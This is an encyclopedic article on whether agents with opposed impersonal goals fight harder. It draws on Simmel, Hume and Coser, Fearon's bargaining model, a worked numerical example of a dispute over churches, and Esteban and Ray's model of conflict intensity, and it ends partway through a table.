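# Conflict between agents with opposed impersonal goals

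## What an impersonal goal is, and why it might make conflict worse

An impersonal goal is a goal about the state of the world, stated without reference to the agent who holds it. The agent may be a person, a church, a state or a machine. Someone who wants a forest left standing has such a goal if she does not mind who saves it or whether she lives to enjoy it. A self-regarding goal, by contrast, is about the agent's own wealth, safety, status or survival. Philosophers also call impersonal goals agent-neutral, or non-indexical, because they can be stated without indexicals, which are words such as "I" or "mine" whose reference shifts with the speaker.

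An old argument in sociology and political theory holds that people fighting for a cause make conflicts worse than selfish people do, at least where the goals are incompatible. A selfish fighter has a reason to stop once he stands to lose more than he can hope to win. A fighter for a cause lacks that reason because he doesn't care about his own losses. He may also mind his enemy's successes in places a selfish fighter would ignore. But his indifference to his own share could make some bargains easier to strike. Whether each of these effects exists, and how large it is, is mostly a matter for evidence, but the terms need to be defined first.

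### Two heirs and two believers

Two heirs each want the family house. A Lutheran and a Calvinist live in the same town, and each wants the whole town to worship his way.

The two heirs quarrel because they have the same goal, which each would put as "I should have the house." The Reformed believer and the Lutheran quarrel because their goals differ, and if the Reformed believer came to share the goal "The town should worship in the Lutheran way," the quarrel would end. People who share a self-regarding goal become rivals if there is not enough to go round, while people who share an impersonal goal become allies and fall out only over what the goal should be.

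The phrase "in his way" is ambiguous. A man who wants the town to worship in his way because it is his has a self-regarding goal, which is to gain standing or mastery. If he wants the town to worship rightly, and thinks the Lutheran way is right, his goal is impersonal. The two men behave alike until one of them changes his mind about doctrine. The first would then want the town to change because he has, while the second would want it to change because he thinks it was in error.

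A little notation makes the contrast exact. Let w be a full description of how things turn out, including who owns what and who got hurt. An heir i ranks outcomes by something like

u_i(w) = x_i(w) − c_i(w)

where x_i is his own share of the estate and c_i is what the dispute cost him. A believer i ranks outcomes by

u_i(w) = g_i(w)

where g_i might be the number of townspeople who worship in the way he thinks right. He counts himself once, like everybody else, and no term stands for his own costs. A broken leg matters to the heir as a broken leg. To the believer it matters as six weeks in which he cannot preach.

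Goals are opposed when success for one agent counts as loss for the other, and fully opposed goals are zero-sum, meaning that one side loses exactly what the other gains. The heirs and the believers both have opposed goals, but the heirs' goals are not fully opposed. Every pound that goes to the lawyers is a loss to both heirs, so they share an interest in keeping the fight short. The believers may have no such shared interest. If the town has N inhabitants and each attends one of the two churches, then g_1 + g_2 = N whatever happens, and no outcome is better for both than another. This is the simplest reason to expect trouble from opposed impersonal goals, and it directly affects the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

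But this reason holds only if the believers care about nothing else. If both also want the town to be at peace, or its children fed, they again share an interest, and that interest is also impersonal. An impersonal goal removes one restraint on conflict, the agent's concern for himself, but other restraints may remain, depending on what the goal includes.

### Unselfishness, opposition and the refusal to compromise

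People who discuss fanatics and martyrs tend to conflate being unselfish, having goals opposed to someone else's, and being unwilling to compromise, though each can occur without the others.

Unselfish people need not be opposed to anyone. If one resident wants the river clean and another wants a school built, both might give all their money without getting in each other's way. An unselfish goal, in the ordinary sense, also need not be impersonal. A father who ruins himself to win the house for his daughter is unselfish, but his goal is personal because it matters to him that she is his daughter. A worker who strikes for his class falls somewhere between the heir and the believer. He may be risking more than he can personally gain, but he also gets the higher wage if the strike succeeds.

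People can have opposed goals without being unselfish, as the heirs show, and they can be stubborn for personal reasons. In *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904), the German sociologist Georg Simmel describes people who pursue a lawsuit to their own harm, long after a sensible person would have settled. He thinks this happens because they identify so closely with their possessions and rights that an attack on these feels like their own destruction. Such litigants ignore costs and reject compromise, even though their goal is highly self-regarding.

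An unselfish man can also compromise readily with a neighbour who opposes him. A believer who measures success by the number of people won over would prefer half the town for certain to a one-in-three chance of the whole town, because the gamble would win him only a third of the town on average. The impersonality of his goal gives him no reason to hold out. If believers do hold out more than heirs, something further must explain it.

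### Simmel: those who fight "not for self"

Simmel offered an explanation in the same essay, the classic statement of the view that impersonality makes conflict harsher. The *American Journal of Sociology* published the essay in English in January 1904.

Simmel begins with conflicts in which people separate the issue from their own personalities. Sometimes this softens enmity. He cites the philosopher Leibniz, who said he would become the follower of his deadly enemy if he could learn something from him. But other people see themselves only as representatives of a claim larger than any individual, and so are "fighting, not for self, but only for the thing itself". Simmel thinks such people can fight with a radicalism and lack of mercy that selfless people of high principle often show in the rest of their lives too. He writes that "because they grant themselves no consideration, they likewise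 have none for others", and that they feel entitled to sacrifice everybody else to an idea for which they are already sacrificing themselves.

An agent who gives her own suffering no special weight does not logically have to give other people's suffering no weight. If her goal is to reduce suffering in the world, she has a reason to spare her enemies. The inference is valid only for goals that don't concern people, such as the purity of a doctrine. It is more plausible as a claim about psychology. People usually plead for mercy by asking someone to imagine suffering the same harm himself, and this may not persuade someone who has already suffered it willingly.

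Simmel's other argument does not depend on people being hard-hearted. Someone fighting for himself can give up what is his. Once people have separated the struggle from themselves and attached it to an issue, Simmel writes, holding back "would be a sin against the content of the interest itself", because they are now representatives with nothing of their own to concede. This is recognisably true of lawyers and trade-union delegates, whatever their temperament, and it suggests that impersonal conflict could be hard to resolve even among mild people.

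Later writers have less often picked up the other half of Simmel's account, which is that impersonal quarrels also lack the small spites and embitterments that personal quarrels produce. The parties fight, in his phrase, "without the sharpness, but also without the mollifyings" of the personal element. Hatred, wounded pride and revenge are absent, but so are pity and the wish to stay on good terms. The argument so far does not establish which loss is greater.

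Simmel thought the labour disputes of his day showed how impersonal goals affect conflict. Since Marx, he says, both sides had come to see the worker's situation as a product of the economic system, independent of any individual's will. People no longer considered an employer a bloodsucker simply for being an employer, or assumed that workers acted from greed. Personal bitterness declined, in Germany mainly through theory and in England through the discipline of the trade unions and employers' associations. But both sides fought more aggressively, with more focus and a clearer sense of purpose, because each man felt he was fighting for something far larger than himself.

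Simmel's main example is the boycott of the Berlin breweries that organised labour mounted in 1894, which he calls one of the most intense local struggles of the decade. He reports that both sides fought with extraordinary energy but without being personally offensive, though they had ready opportunities to be. During the dispute, two of the party leaders published their views of it in the same journal. They agreed about the facts and differed only over what should follow from them. Simmel concludes that this common ground made the struggle more intense and harder to reconcile.

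This is weak evidence. Simmel relies on his own impression of the boycott's intensity and doesn't compare it with a similar dispute in which tempers ran high, so we can't tell whether civility made it fiercer or merely failed to calm it. The brewers also had money at stake and the workers had their livelihoods, so the boycott is an odd example of a struggle for an impersonal goal. It does support the more modest point that two parties can be polite to each other and agree on all the facts, yet still be far from settling.

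Simmel regards a lawsuit as an absolute conflict, since the parties use every available means and admit nothing that does not serve the contest. Handing the matter to attorneys removes whatever is personal and irrelevant. Yet a lawsuit is also about the safest kind of conflict, because both parties submit to the same law, follow the same forms and accept that the weight of the evidence will decide. Litigants can safely be relentless because a judge will stop them, but the two believers have no judge. Simmel also reports Kant's view that a war in which neither side limits its means must become a war of extermination, because assassination and treachery destroy the trust in the enemy's way of thinking that peace requires. If that is right, much of the damage in an impersonal conflict will depend on whether the parties recognise any common rules, and only some of it on how selfless they are.

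### Why a concession can look like treason

Simmel thought that impersonal struggle sharpens most visibly when both parties pursue the same purpose. In his example, a scientific controversy, two scholars both want to establish the truth. If one politely refrains from exposing the other's errors, or makes peace before the question is settled, he betrays the truth, for whose sake they kept personal matters out of the dispute.

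The example is a strange one for an account of enmity, because the scholars' goals are not opposed. Each has a reason to want to lose if he is wrong, and their mercilessness is a method that serves them both. The example does show how a question of fact differs from a dispute over property. Two heirs can split an estate and each get half, but the midpoint between two answers to a question of fact is just a third answer, which may well be worse than either.

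This attitude causes trouble when people carry it over from finding out what is true to deciding how others should live. Simmel observes that in disputes over church doctrine even the smallest divergence involves a logical contradiction, so its size makes no difference in principle. Soon after the Protestants broke with Rome, they split among themselves over what he calls the most trivial question. In the seventeenth century, Lutherans and Reformed often said that it was easier to side with the Papists than with the other Protestant confession. When Catholics in Bern needed somewhere to hold their service in 1875, the pope let them use a Reformed church but not the church of the Old Catholics, a group that had recently broken with Rome.

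Simmel himself offers two rival explanations for such cases. The first is that people who closely resemble each other feel any remaining difference more keenly. His examples are family quarrels over trifles and the mutual hatred of small neighbouring states. People in a family quarrel need not be fighting for a cause. The second explanation, from the second part of the essay, is that struggling minorities often reject concessions in order to stay united. Under James II, and again under William and Mary, the English government repeatedly approached the Baptists, Quakers and other dissenters, and got no response. A partial concession would have tempted their more yielding members to form compromise parties. Here the refusal is a tactic, and a self-regarding one if the group counts as the self. An observer who saw only that the Quakers turned down an offer could not tell whether they did so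 because they believed the truth was indivisible or because they feared a split.

### Hume on parties of interest and parties of principle

A century and a half before Simmel, the Scottish philosopher David Hume drew much the same distinction between kinds of conflict in *Of Parties in General*. He divides factions into personal ones, which rest on friendship or animosity between their members, and real ones, which rest on differences of interest, principle or affection (by which he means attachment to a particular family or ruler). He calls factions from interest "the most reasonable, and the most excusable", because people are selfish and nobles and commons who each hold power in a state will naturally pursue different interests. He considers parties from abstract principle peculiar to modern times and perhaps the most unaccountable thing that had yet appeared in human affairs. When the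 principle is religious, he says, such parties are more furious than the cruellest factions that ever arose from interest and ambition.

Hume is puzzled that religious parties fight, because they seem to have nothing to fight about. Opposed political principles lead to contrary actions. If one man thinks the crown belongs to one family and his neighbour thinks it belongs to another, they cannot both have their way. In religion, everyone could follow his own course without interfering with anyone else. Hume compares this to two men travelling in opposite directions on a highway, who can pass each other easily if the road is broad enough. Yet men reasoning from opposite religious principles collide, though one would expect them to have enough room to pass.

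The highway image assumes that each traveller cares only about his own journey. It fits a believer who wants only to worship rightly himself, and his fury at people who worship differently is puzzling. But if a believer wants the whole town to worship rightly, every neighbour who worships differently sets back his goal, so they cannot simply pass each other. Hume himself explains the fury by saying that agreement fortifies the human mind and contradiction disturbs it, even on the most speculative questions. He adds historical accidents, chiefly that Christianity had an independent priesthood and arose in a learned world that obliged it to build a precise system of doctrine, which gave people exact propositions to disagree about.

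Hume allows that the religious divisions among the people are factions of principle, but says that those among the priests, whom he calls the prime movers, are "really factions of interest". Parties are also seldom purely of one kind. This makes it hard to use religious wars as evidence about impersonal goals, since the leaders may want land and revenue while their followers want heaven, and both will profess the same motives. In a companion essay, *Of the Parties of Great Britain*, Hume proposes something close to a test. At the outbreak of the English Civil War, the two sides' hopes of success were nearly equal, so self-interest gave people no general reason to prefer one of them, and they followed their principles. Hume therefore calls Roundhead and Cavalier "merely parties of principle".

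Hume, however, supports his claim that principle makes conflict fiercer than interest does only with examples, and one of them counts against it. The Prasini and Veneti, the Greens and Blues of the eastern Roman empire, divided over the colour of the livery in horse races. They began with neither a principle nor an interest at stake, yet Hume says they kept up their hostility until they had ruined the government. This suggests that team loyalty alone can make a conflict fierce.

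### Coser and the claim as a proposition

Simmel wrote in aphorisms, which are hard to test. In *The Functions of Social Conflict*, the sociologist Lewis Coser (1956) worked through the subject as a series of propositions about when conflict helps or harms a group, including a chapter on ideology. Stated as a proposition of this kind, the passage about fighting "not for self" predicts that, other things being equal, people who see themselves as representatives of a cause will fight more radically and with less mercy than people who fight for personal reasons.

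Other things are rarely equal, and Coser gives some of the reasons. Members of close-knit groups suppress their quarrels, so grievances build up and all surface when conflict does break out. Coser concludes that the closer the group, the more intense the conflict. When people belong to many groups whose disputes cut across one another, no single conflict takes up their whole lives, so each stays milder. Movements devoted to a cause are often close-knit and often take up their members' whole lives. That alone might make them fight bitterly, whatever their goals.

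Coser also distinguishes realistic from nonrealistic conflict, and the distinction counts against Simmel's view. A realistic conflict is a means to a specific result, and the parties can replace it if they find a better means. A nonrealistic conflict releases tension, and any suitable enemy will do. Someone who cares about how the world turns out, and not about herself, should be an especially realistic fighter and stop as soon as persuasion or a settlement promises a better result. If someone who claims to serve a cause turns down terms that would advance it further than fighting could, then her goal is not quite what she says it is, she has misjudged her chances, or her cause cannot be achieved in part.

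### The claims that evidence has to decide

The argument that impersonal goals make conflict worse therefore consists of separate claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

- Agents with impersonal goals ignore personal costs. If this is right, the threat of injury or ruin should deter the heirs and leave the believers unmoved, except so far as it weakens their power to carry on.

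- They lose from the other's success anywhere. An heir does not care whether his rival inherits a second house in another county. A believer whose goal covers the whole world cares about every parish in it, so that drawing a border between the two sides would settle nothing. How far this reaches depends on the scope of the goal: if a man minds only about his own town, his quarrel ends at the town's edge.

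- They refuse compromise. On theoretical grounds this is the shakiest claim, because the believer who counts heads will take half the town when half is the better bet. Evidence for it has to rule out pride, a poor offer and the fear of splitting one's own side.

- Against all of these, they can trade where selfish agents cannot. A person who wants nothing for himself can give up money, office or credit without feeling it as a loss, and can accept as payment a change in the world that brings him no benefit at all. Philosophers call such an exchange a moral trade when each party thinks the world better for it by its own moral view. Two selfish heirs have no use for a payment of that sort.

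## How opposed goals shrink the room for a settlement

Both sides in a war usually know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, and they fight anyway. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated this as a puzzle about bargaining. He argued that even when each side expects to gain more than it loses, the two could agree in advance on roughly what the war would decide and keep what it would have destroyed. The expected gain is therefore not enough to explain a war between people who reason well, and an explanation also has to show what stopped them from reaching such an agreement.

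Fearon wrote about states, but his argument applies to any two parties who can either settle or fight. It also gives a way to measure how much the room for a settlement shrinks when two believers disregard harm to themselves, and how much further it shrinks if each also objects to what the other achieves.

### Why there is normally something to agree on

In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each of them on average, so neither should accept less than $30, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. Each person's share can therefore fall anywhere between $30 and $70, a range of $40, which equals the total they would have spent on the fight.

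The general version is hardly longer. Let x be the share of the stake that goes to side A in a settlement, so that B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the fight costs the two sides c_A and c_B. On average, fighting is worth

p − c_A to A, and (1 − p) − c_B to B.

A prefers a settlement to fighting if x is more than p − c_A, and B does if x is less than p + c_B. The bargaining range lies between these limits, so its width is c_A + c_B. The odds of winning move the range without changing its width. If A is much stronger, B will get a poor deal, but a better one than it could expect from fighting.

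Fearon makes three assumptions, which he considers mild. First, there is some true probability that A would win, and the parties know that it exists even if they disagree about what it is. Second, they would rather take half the stake for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing, which is reasonable for most people, though perhaps not for fanatics. Third, they can divide the stake as finely as they like.

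His cost terms measure costs relative to the stakes, so two states with little to win from each other have a large c even if the war would do little damage. Someone who cares enormously about the stake has a tiny c, however much he values his own safety. A man who ignores his injuries and a selfish man fighting for an enormous prize therefore look the same in the model. Historians who find that an army fought on regardless of its losses can't tell from this alone whether its soldiers were selfless.

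### How the parties miss it

If there is nearly always a range of settlements the parties would accept, something must keep them from agreeing on one. Fearon accepts three such obstacles: private information, the inability to make binding promises, and stakes that cannot be divided.

Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and it has reasons to lie about them. A party that would settle for little can gain by claiming that it would fight for more. Fearon analyses a simple game in which A makes a demand and B either gives in or fights, while A is unsure how much B minds the losses of war. He proves that letting B first make a statement without penalty changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demands at random. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined party would not dare, such as mobilising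 its troops, and such actions carry their own risk of war.

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had no good way to correct the Russians, because assurances about the quality of the Japanese army would not have persuaded them and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

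Parties may also agree on everything relevant and still not trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. A rising power also has trouble making credible promises. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army, and a Russian promise to go easy on Austria in the Balkans would not have reassured them, because nobody could have held Russia to it once it had grown stronger. Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Finns refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because they thought Stalin would use them to press for more.

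Fearon is less convinced by the idea that some stakes cannot be divided. The usual examples are which prince should take a throne and, within a country, the law on abortion. But most disputes involve several issues, and the parties can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done for construction contracts. Doubtless no one in 1870 thought of having the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate, but Fearon attributes this to convention and domestic politics, not to anything about thrones that makes alternating impossible.

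The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the problem with indivisible stakes is really that the two sides cannot make binding promises. Since fighting harms both sides, there is always some arrangement they would both prefer, even if it is a lottery, but it is difficult to get them to honour it. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the example of two countries that could draw lots for a holy site. The loser would have no reason to give up the site unless something bound it to the result.

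Powell also doubts that private information can explain long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. Similarly, the standard account would have Britain fighting in 1939 because it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler and offered too little. In Powell's reading, Britain fought as it became more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to give. Learning what an opponent wants helps if he wants less than one feared, but makes war more likely if he wants something intolerable.

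### An example in numbers

The following example and its numbers are invented for this reference, but the idea of a war that destroys part of what is in dispute comes from Powell.

Two sides, A and B, contest one unit of a resource, say the churches of a province. If they settle, A holds a share x and B holds 1 − x. If they fight, each side wins with probability 0.5, and the war destroys a fraction d = 0.2 of the churches, so the winner holds 0.8 and the loser nothing. Each side also suffers a personal loss c = 0.1 from its own dead and injured, measured in the same units.

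Suppose both sides are selfish. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3 to each. A accepts any share from 0.3 upwards, and B will let A have up to 0.7, so the range of acceptable settlements is 0.4 wide. Half of this comes from the churches that peace saves (d = 0.2), and half from the personal costs it spares the two sides (2c = 0.2).

Now suppose that neither side gives any weight to its own dead and injured. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, and the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so its width is only d, or 0.2. Both sides still have a reason to settle, because a war would destroy a fifth of the churches where each wants what it considers the right doctrine to be preached. Indifference to personal cost halves the range but can't close it on its own as long as fighting destroys something that both sides want.

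So far, each side has treated a church in the other's hands as no better or worse than one that has burnt down. Many believers would consider it worse, because they think preaching error does harm. To allow for this, let each side lose k for every unit that the other holds. At k = 0.5, a side would just be willing to burn one of its own churches to burn two of the other's, and at k = 1 it would trade them one for one.

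Leaving personal costs out for the moment, a settlement is worth this much to A:

x − k(1 − x) = (1 + k)x − k

In a war, A has an even chance of holding 1 − d while B holds nothing, and an even chance of the reverse. On average, the war is worth

½(1 − d) − ½k(1 − d) = ½(1 − d)(1 − k)

A therefore settles only if

(1 + k)x − k ≥ ½(1 − d)(1 − k)

which means that its share x must be at least

m = [k + ½(1 − d)(1 − k)] / (1 + k)

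B is in the same position, so it also demands at least m and will let A have at most 1 − m. The range runs from m to 1 − m, and its width is

1 − 2m = [(1 + k) − 2k − (1 − d)(1 − k)] / (1 + k) = d(1 − k) / (1 + k)

The numerator of this fraction is the joint loss that peace avoids, measured by the two sides' own values. A war destroys d of the churches. Whichever side would have held them loses d, but the other side gains kd from their destruction, so the joint loss is only d(1 − k). The denominator is the loss from conceding a church. When A gives one up, it loses 1 from no longer having the church and k from B using it, for a total of 1 + k. Opposed goals therefore leave the two sides with less to gain from peace, and any given gain offsets a smaller concession.

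At k = 0.5 the range has shrunk to 0.067, from 0.467 to 0.533. At k = 1 it narrows to a single point, an exactly equal split, which both sides would accept but neither prefers to fighting. Above k = 1 no settlement is possible. At k = 1.5, for instance, each side demands at least 0.52 of the churches, and no division can give them both that much.

To bring back personal costs, subtract c from what the war is worth to each side. The width becomes

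[d(1 − k) + 2c] / (1 + k)

which at k = 1 is 0.1.

| k, the loss from each unit the other side holds | Settlements when each side bears a personal cost of 0.1 | Settlements when neither counts a personal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 to 0.70 (width 0.40) | 0.40 to 0.60 (width 0.20) |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 (width 0.20) | 0.467 to 0.533 (width 0.067) |
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 (width 0.10) | 0.50 only (width 0) |
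| 1.5 | 0.48 to 0.52 (width 0.04) | none |
| 2 | 0.50 only (width 0) | none |

Ignoring personal losses and minding the other side's success have separate effects on the room for a settlement. Two selfless sides that don't mind each other's churches have exactly as much room to settle as two self-interested sides with k = 0.5. People who detest each other's success but still value their own lives can settle until k reaches 2. With these numbers, the range of possible settlements closes at k = 1 only when both effects are present.

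The value of k also has no fixed connection with whether a goal is impersonal. An heir who would rather see the family house burn than see his brother in it has a personal motive and a k above zero. A conservationist who wants a forest left standing may have a k of zero, because a wheat field is no worse to her than bare ash. Clifton, writing about advanced AI systems, describes spite similarly. Harm to the opponent partly offsets a spiteful agent's own losses from conflict, so the agent prefers fewer settlements to fighting. He thinks agents that suffer no net loss from conflict are unlikely, and treats them as the extreme of a spectrum.

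### Why a narrow range is dangerous

If the two sides knew everything relevant and could make binding commitments, they would settle inside a range of 0.067 as reliably as inside a range of 0.4. The width matters because of Fearon's obstacles, and he notes that private information and indivisible stakes may cause more trouble when few enforceable agreements are available.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that each side thinks its chance of winning is 55 per cent when it is really 50. Each now demands 0.04 more than before, so the range of possible settlements narrows by 0.08, whatever the value of k. The selfish sides still have a range of 0.32, and the sides that ignore personal costs have 0.12. If the latter also have a k of 0.5, no range is left, and slight overconfidence has led to war. A small advantage in striking first narrows the range by the same amount. If whoever attacks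 first wins 55 per cent of the time, each side needs 0.04 more to refrain from attacking, and the last pair again has no settlement that would hold.

Or suppose that the churches belong to three equal districts, and that nobody can split a district. The possible compromises are then one third for A and two thirds for B, or the reverse. Both fall inside the selfish range of 0.3 to 0.7 but outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that remains once the sides ignore their own casualties. To reach a settlement, sides that ignore their own casualties would need a lottery or a payment, and some way of enforcing it.

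Low personal costs also change how the parties bargain. In Fearon's game of demand and response, A has to guess how much B minds the costs of war. A larger demand brings A more if B gives in, but makes B more likely to fight. Fearon proves that if A's own costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. An agent who doesn't mind being hurt will push harder, even when there are many settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

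None of this predicts that a particular pair will fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a critique of Fearon's account, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon partly agrees, because private information and the lack of an enforcer are permanent features of international politics and so can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. The width of the range, at least, varies from one dispute to the next.

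### Costs that selfless agents still count

Few real agents would give no weight to their own side's deaths and injuries, as the right-hand column of the table assumes a selfless side does. Like the believer with the broken leg, they mind death and injury as obstacles to their work, so their c is above zero, and it is higher the harder they are to replace. A foot soldier in a large movement might reasonably think that the cause would get on without him, while the founder of a small sect might reasonably think that his cause depends on him, and so take better care of himself than a selfish man would.

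At k = 1 with no personal costs, Fearon's puzzle doesn't arise. Each side values the destruction of the other's churches exactly as much as it regrets the loss of its own, so war wastes nothing by their standards, and a mediator can't point to a settlement that both would prefer. The people who live in the province still lose a fifth of their churches, though they may have wanted only a place to worship.

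If the fighters' goals include other people's welfare, each side counts more casualties than a selfish side would. A selfish side counts only its own, at 0.1, while a side that cares equally about all casualties, including its enemy's, counts 0.2. Two such sides with k = 0 have a range of d + 4c, or 0.6, which is 50% wider than the selfish range. Giving up self-concern therefore narrows the range only if the agent doesn't replace it with a wider concern for people.

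### Private and public prizes

The example treated each side as a single agent. In a large conflict, thousands of people on each side decide separately how much to contribute, and the prize often can't be divided. In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization* (2011), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray model such conflicts and distinguish two kinds of prize. The winners divide a private prize, such as the revenue from an oil field, so each gets less if there are more of them. A public prize, such as a state religion, applies to everyone, including the losers, and each winner enjoys it just as much however large the winning group is.

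The model has the following parts.

- The population consists of N people in m groups, and group i makes up a fraction n_i of it.
- The total prize is worth 1 per head of the population. A fraction λ of it is public and the rest is private.
- δ_ij is the distance between groups i and j. It measures how much a member of group i loses if j's choice of public goods prevails instead of i's own.
- Each person contributes some amount r of resources (money, time, risk) at a personal cost c(r), which rises more and more steeply as r grows.
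- A group's chance of winning is its share of everything that all the groups contribute.
- ρ is the average contribution per head, and measures how intense the conflict is.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that people give to the payoffs of other members of their own group.

Esteban and Ray derive an approximate formula for the intensity of the conflict:

ρ c′(ρ) ≈ (1 − λ)(1 − α)(m − 1)/N + λ(1 − α)G/N + α[λP + (1 − λ)F]

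Here c′(ρ) is the cost of contributing slightly more when one already contributes ρ. The left-hand side rises with ρ, so whatever raises the right-hand side makes the conflict more intense. The first two terms on the right have N underneath and become negligible in a large population. (G is a version of the Gini index, which here measures the average distance between groups: the sum of n_i n_j δ_ij over all pairs.) The formula then reduces to

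ρ c′(ρ) ≈ α[λP + (1 − λ)F]

F, the index of fractionalization, is the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups. It equals the sum of n_i(1 − n_i) over all groups. P, an index of polarization, is the sum of n_i² n_j δ_ij over all pairs of groups. The more public the prize, the greater the weight on P.

The square in P is the important difference, and it arises because the two kinds of prize reward large groups differently. A member deciding how much to contribute considers what victory would bring her and, weighted by α, her fellow members. If her group doubles in size, she has twice as many fellow members to consider. Each of them would get half as much of a private prize, so the two changes cancel out, but each would still get the full benefit of a public prize, so her reason to contribute doubles. Large groups therefore fight hard over public prizes, and a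 society is most prone to intense conflict over them when it consists of two big blocs that are far apart.

When groups are equal in size and equally distant from each other, dividing the population into more groups reduces conflict over a public prize, such as the state religion, but increases conflict over a private one, such as oil revenue. Let the distance between groups be 1, let α be 1, and let the cost of contributing be ½r², so that the left-hand side is ρ². If the prize is wholly public, two groups give P = 0.25 and a conflict intensity of 0.5, while ten groups give P = 0.09 and an intensity of 0.3. If it is wholly private, two groups give F = 0.5 and an intensity of about 0.71, while ten groups give F = 0.9 and an intensity of about 0.95.

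The formula is exact in this case but is generally an approximation, because it treats each group's chance of winning as equal to its share of the population. Esteban and Ray checked it against exact solutions for randomly generated societies of five groups. In their basic set-up, its correlation with the exact solutions was about 0.99 when the prize was wholly or mostly private and 0.88 when it was wholly public. The formula tends to overstate conflict over public prizes, because small groups contribute disproportionately little.

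In the model, whether people fight harder over a public prize or a private one depends on how much the public prize matters to them. With two equal groups, P is δ/4 and F is ½, so the public prize produces the fiercer conflict only if δ is more than 2. Each winner of a private prize gets 2, his own share and a loser's, and the public prize has to matter more than that. People will therefore fight harder over a state religion than over oil if they would find it very bad to live under the wrong religion, but not if they would merely find it irritating.

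Esteban and Ray describe a counterpart to the parameter k in the earlier example. They note that a group might care which of its rivals wins a private prize, out of hatred or envy. They define this part of the payoff as public, because it depends on how things turn out for everyone and the group feels it without holding any of the money. When each side minds the other's churches, a prize they could divide becomes partly public.

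Deciding how public a real prize is can be difficult. Ray and Esteban (2017), in *Conflict and Development*, argue that economic gain underlies even conflicts that seem to come entirely from religious or ethnic hatred. A group that drives its rivals out of a trade or off the land takes over their customers or their fields, whatever it said it was fighting for. Hume made a similar observation about priests. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested the model on data about ethnic divisions and found that all three of its indices were significantly correlated with conflict. The model doesn't explain how conflicts begin, since it assumes that one is already under way. Esteban and Ray think that the prospect of a very costly conflict may deter people from starting it.

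The model's assumption about people's concern for one another matters most for impersonal goals. At α = 0, each person contributes only for his own benefit. In a large population his contribution barely affects the result, so he leaves the fighting to others, and under the formula the intensity of the conflict is close to zero for either kind of prize. A large conflict therefore requires people to act for the sake of others, or as if they did. Esteban and Ray allow α to stand for altruism and for the promises, threats and monitoring that a group uses to get its members to contribute, so an army of conscripts can have as high an α as an army of volunteers.

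Even when α is read as altruism, it extends only to a person's own group. People in the model give no weight to anyone outside it, and they still count what they give up by contributing. They are more like a worker who strikes for his class than a believer who wants the whole town to worship rightly. Esteban and Ray also work out a version in which α equals λ, on the idea that people may care more about one another when the prize is more public, as in a civil rights movement. In that version, conflict over a wholly private prize nearly disappears when the population is large. But the version assumes that a public cause draws people together, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

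Esteban and Ray's model can be changed slightly to represent an impersonal goal, though they do not make this change themselves. Suppose a believer thinks that the right state religion would benefit everyone, heretics included, by the same amount δ. She then fights for the whole population of N people, however small her own group is. The extra n_i drops out of the formula, G replaces P, and with two equal groups at a distance of 1 the intensity rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. The change is greatest for small groups. In the original model, members of a tiny sect contribute little to a fight over the state religion because so few people they care about would gain. If they believe they are fighting for everyone's good, they contribute at least as much per head as the majority does.

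## Fanatical and unbounded values

In the hypothetical war over a province's churches, each side valued each additional church equally, so it would accept any share larger than it could expect to win by fighting. Few people value things so evenly. Some want the whole and care little for half, while others would be content with a small share. Changing this assumption can triple the range of settlements that both sides would accept, or eliminate it, even if nobody becomes more or less selfish.

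People use the word "fanatic" for at least four kinds of agent: a keen gambler, someone who can always imagine a prize big enough to justify another gamble, someone who won't trade one particular good for any amount of others, and someone who is certain of his cause, thinks his enemies are evil and will do anything to beat them. All four are hard to bargain with, but for different reasons, so an offer that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

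### Appetite for risk

In a simpler version of the same war, there are no personal costs and neither side dislikes what the other does with its churches. Each side has a 50% chance of ending up with 0.8 of the churches and a 50% chance of ending up with none. The guaranteed share it would accept instead of fighting depends on how its utility, or satisfaction, grows with its share x. This assumes that each side picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

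If an agent's utility is the square root of its share of the churches, the first few churches matter most. Fighting is then worth ½ × √0.8, or about 0.447, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.2. If utility is linear, every church matters equally, and the equivalent guaranteed share is 0.4. If utility is the square of the share, the last few churches matter most. Fighting is then worth ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, the same as a guaranteed share of about 0.57.

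| Utility of a share x | Expected utility of fighting | Smallest share accepted | Divisions that two such agents would both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.447 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| x | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
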